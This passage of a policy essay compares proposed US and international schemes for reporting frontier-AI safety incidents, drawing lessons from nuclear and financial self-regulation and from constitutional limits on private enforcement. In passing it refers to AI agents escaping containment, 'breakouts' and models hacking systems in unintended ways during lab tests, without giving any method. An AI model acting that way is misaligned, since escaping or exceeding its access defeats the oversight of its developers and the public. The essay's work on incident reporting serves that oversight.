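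The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would voluntarily share those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Developers would be "encouraged" to vet key staff, and would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities that appeared after release.

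A review that begins 30 days before release comes too late for many incidents, because developers are already using the models internally by then. The reviewing body could have tested the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack without hearing of the attack.

The Trump administration was considering a similar body, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. An executive order in June had already told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five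 Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

The FINRA-like plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to create a body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It is the only one of these plans for a FINRA-like body known to include incident reporting, but the companies haven't explained how they would enforce the reporting. By early December they had apparently not launched the body.

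### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The AI accord requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Such behavior would be a good trigger for a duty to report, since the duty wouldn't depend on harm. But the accord requires reports only to the company's own board committee, which could keep an incident quiet without breaking any promise in the accord.

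The accord also sets no penalties and appoints no agency to supervise it. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that companies can choose their own auditors, that nothing defines what makes an auditor independent, and that companies do not have to publish the audit results. Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing but did not join the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

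The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them in public. That could work against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. It wouldn't help much with a hidden incident, because no signatory promised to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

### Developments since October 2026

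The accord's signatories met US officials on 3 December and agreed to deadlines, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and their board committees will aim to have met to review compliance. The deadlines improve on a general promise because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. None of the deadlines concerns telling a government about an incident.

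Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, one of several competing proposals there, that would have developers report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

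The evaluator's duty is a useful addition because it binds someone other than the company that had the incident. But it depends on an "imminent enumerated risk", so an evaluator who found evidence of an old, harmless breakout might not have to report it. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, which is a reason to examine the thresholds closely.

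Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Their executives would certify safety and compliance every three months under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has published a framework but has not introduced a bill. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

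The table compares these texts. The administration's FINRA-like plan is missing because no official version is public.

| Text | Duty to report incidents | Duty to cooperate | Penalties on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | None | No duty to hand over records or testify | None |
| Joint Commitment | Only to the company's own board committee | None, though an auditor will need some access | None |
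| Planned Standards Authority | Standards planned but not published | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft bill | To the Department of Commerce | Regular reviews by outside evaluators | None in Baker Botts' summary |
| Jayapal's framework | None in Broadband Breakfast's account | Federal testing of high-risk systems | Perjury, for executives who sign false certificates |

Jayapal's certificate is the only measure here that clearly exposes an individual to punishment. It would force an executive to ask four times a year whether anything had gone wrong. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an executive whose staff had told her nothing could sign honestly.

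International commitments have been no stricter. In November, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a promise of monitoring, reporting and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and the businesses that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that their backers don't intend them to shape regulation.

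The next official American statement may come in early 2027. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, and it is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### How nuclear operators police each other

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months before that accident, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant and the operators had misread the signs, but they recovered in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who made a similar mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open there.

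Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the US belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants inspects and grades each site. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's shared insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Plants also report their near misses to INPO, which analyses them and warns the other plants.

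INPO keeps nearly all of this confidential so that people will be frank. It gave its reports on plant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission didn't publish them. A campaign group sued to obtain them, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Commission could keep such voluntary reports secret. People living near a plant may therefore never hear of a mistake there that engineers at other plants can learn from.

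The Commission also gives INPO's criticism its force. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concludes that INPO could not have succeeded without the Commission behind it.

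INPO and the Commission can both miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had, over years, eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The owner later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case over its staff's false statements to the Commission.

AI companies could copy INPO's peer visits and its exchange of near-miss reports quite quickly, without a new law. Confidential visits might help with the isolation failures several laboratories have had in tests. But AI developers have more reason to hide things from each other than nuclear operators did. Most nuclear plants belonged to utilities with regional monopolies, which lost no customers by explaining a fault to an engineer from another state. An AI developer might reveal a trade secret by describing how its agent escaped.

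INPO's members also face a federal regulator with inspectors stationed at every plant. The planned Standards Authority would have no comparable regulator to back it in the US, so a laboratory could ignore a bad review.

### Capture by the largest companies

The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, called the largest laboratories a cartel after they confirmed that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He runs a competitor, so he has an interest in criticising them. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would presumably help decide which incidents the body's members must report, and all three have had incidents they might prefer to exclude. They could also write rules that only a rich company can afford to follow.

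Hassabis would put independent experts on the board, and FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that this is probably not enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest. It proposes that neutral funders pay for the safety standards and that the industry's money go only to shared testing equipment. It compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

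The problem is worse in AI because there are fewer firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it loses little income by expelling one. An AI body might have ten members, and expelling one could cost it a tenth of its income or more. A levy that every large developer must pay by law, even if it disagrees with the body's decisions, would remove most of the financial pressure not to expel members.

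The same crisis ended a scheme in which large investment banks volunteered for supervision by the SEC. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed it in September 2008 and concluded that voluntary regulation doesn't work, partly because the banks could withdraw whenever they liked. The Joint Commitment has the same weakness, since its participants can also withdraw whenever they like.

A self-regulatory body may also receive good reports and do nothing. Between 2003 and 2005, several people warned FINRA's predecessor that Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, might be running a fraud. Its staff doubted that his certificates of deposit fell within their jurisdiction, and the fraud went on until 2009, when investors lost billions of dollars. The SEC suspected him early but was also slow to act, so a public regulator doesn't solve this problem by itself. Sending each serious report to both bodies would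 at least let one notice when the other had done nothing.

### Constitutional limits on private enforcement

Congress can't simply hand government power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working conditions for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal agency set them. FINRA depends on the later ruling, because the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

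*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) limited FINRA's power to expel firms immediately, because an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of defying an earlier order and was seeking to expel it through a fast-track hearing. An expelled firm would have to close at once and might not survive until the SEC heard its appeal. The court let the hearing continue.

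Horse racing may be a closer parallel to AI, because Congress created a new private body to regulate it in 2020, under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the body's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, because it could investigate and punish people while the Commission only reviewed the results. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court approved a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company made calculations and a federal agency made the decisions. Shortly afterwards, it told all three courts to reconsider their horse racing rulings.

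Under the most cautious reading of these cases, a federal agency should approve an AI industry body's rules and be able to suspend a heavy penalty before it takes effect. The agency should review the body's decisions afterwards rather than choose what it asks staff, who might otherwise gain the right to refuse to incriminate themselves.

The Standards Authority, as its founders plan it, would largely avoid the constitutional objection, because it would have no government power and its members would join by choice. But members could also leave, and the body couldn't shut anyone out of the industry unless Congress made membership compulsory. The constitutional objection would become serious only if Congress did that.

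The power to exclude companies from the market can also be dangerous when the government holds it. Cato asks whether officials might punish a company under the Joint Commitment with export controls that amount to a ban, and warns that the executive would need little justification. A reporting law can avoid this by listing the permitted penalties and letting only a court or tribunal impose the heaviest ones. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury trial before it can fine them. A federal AI regulator might also have to go to court to fine someone for a false report.

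### Dividing the work

The state should enforce the duty to report serious incidents externally. It can bind companies that refuse to join an industry body, and it doesn't risk losing membership fees by penalising a large company. It should also receive the reports directly, even if an industry body gets a copy.

The strongest objection to state enforcement is that regulators lack expertise, because most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies. A regulator could borrow engineers for an investigation, as long as they hadn't recently worked for the company involved or a close rival. Many reporting cases also require less technical skill than testing a model. An investigator doesn't need to know how the model works to establish when an engineer opened an alert and when the company told the authorities.

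An industry body is better suited to handling near misses, running peer inspections and questioning individuals. It could start with contracts and a small register of the people who control logs and test environments. If it found that someone on the register had hidden an incident, it could recommend an industry-wide ban, which would take effect after a federal agency reviewed it.

In the opening example, Halden would search its backups and report the deletion to the state, which could fine Halden if its safeguards had been poor. The industry body would question the engineer under her contract, even though she had left. If she refused to answer, her new employer would have to take her off any work involving logs. She could appeal to the federal agency, and then to a court.
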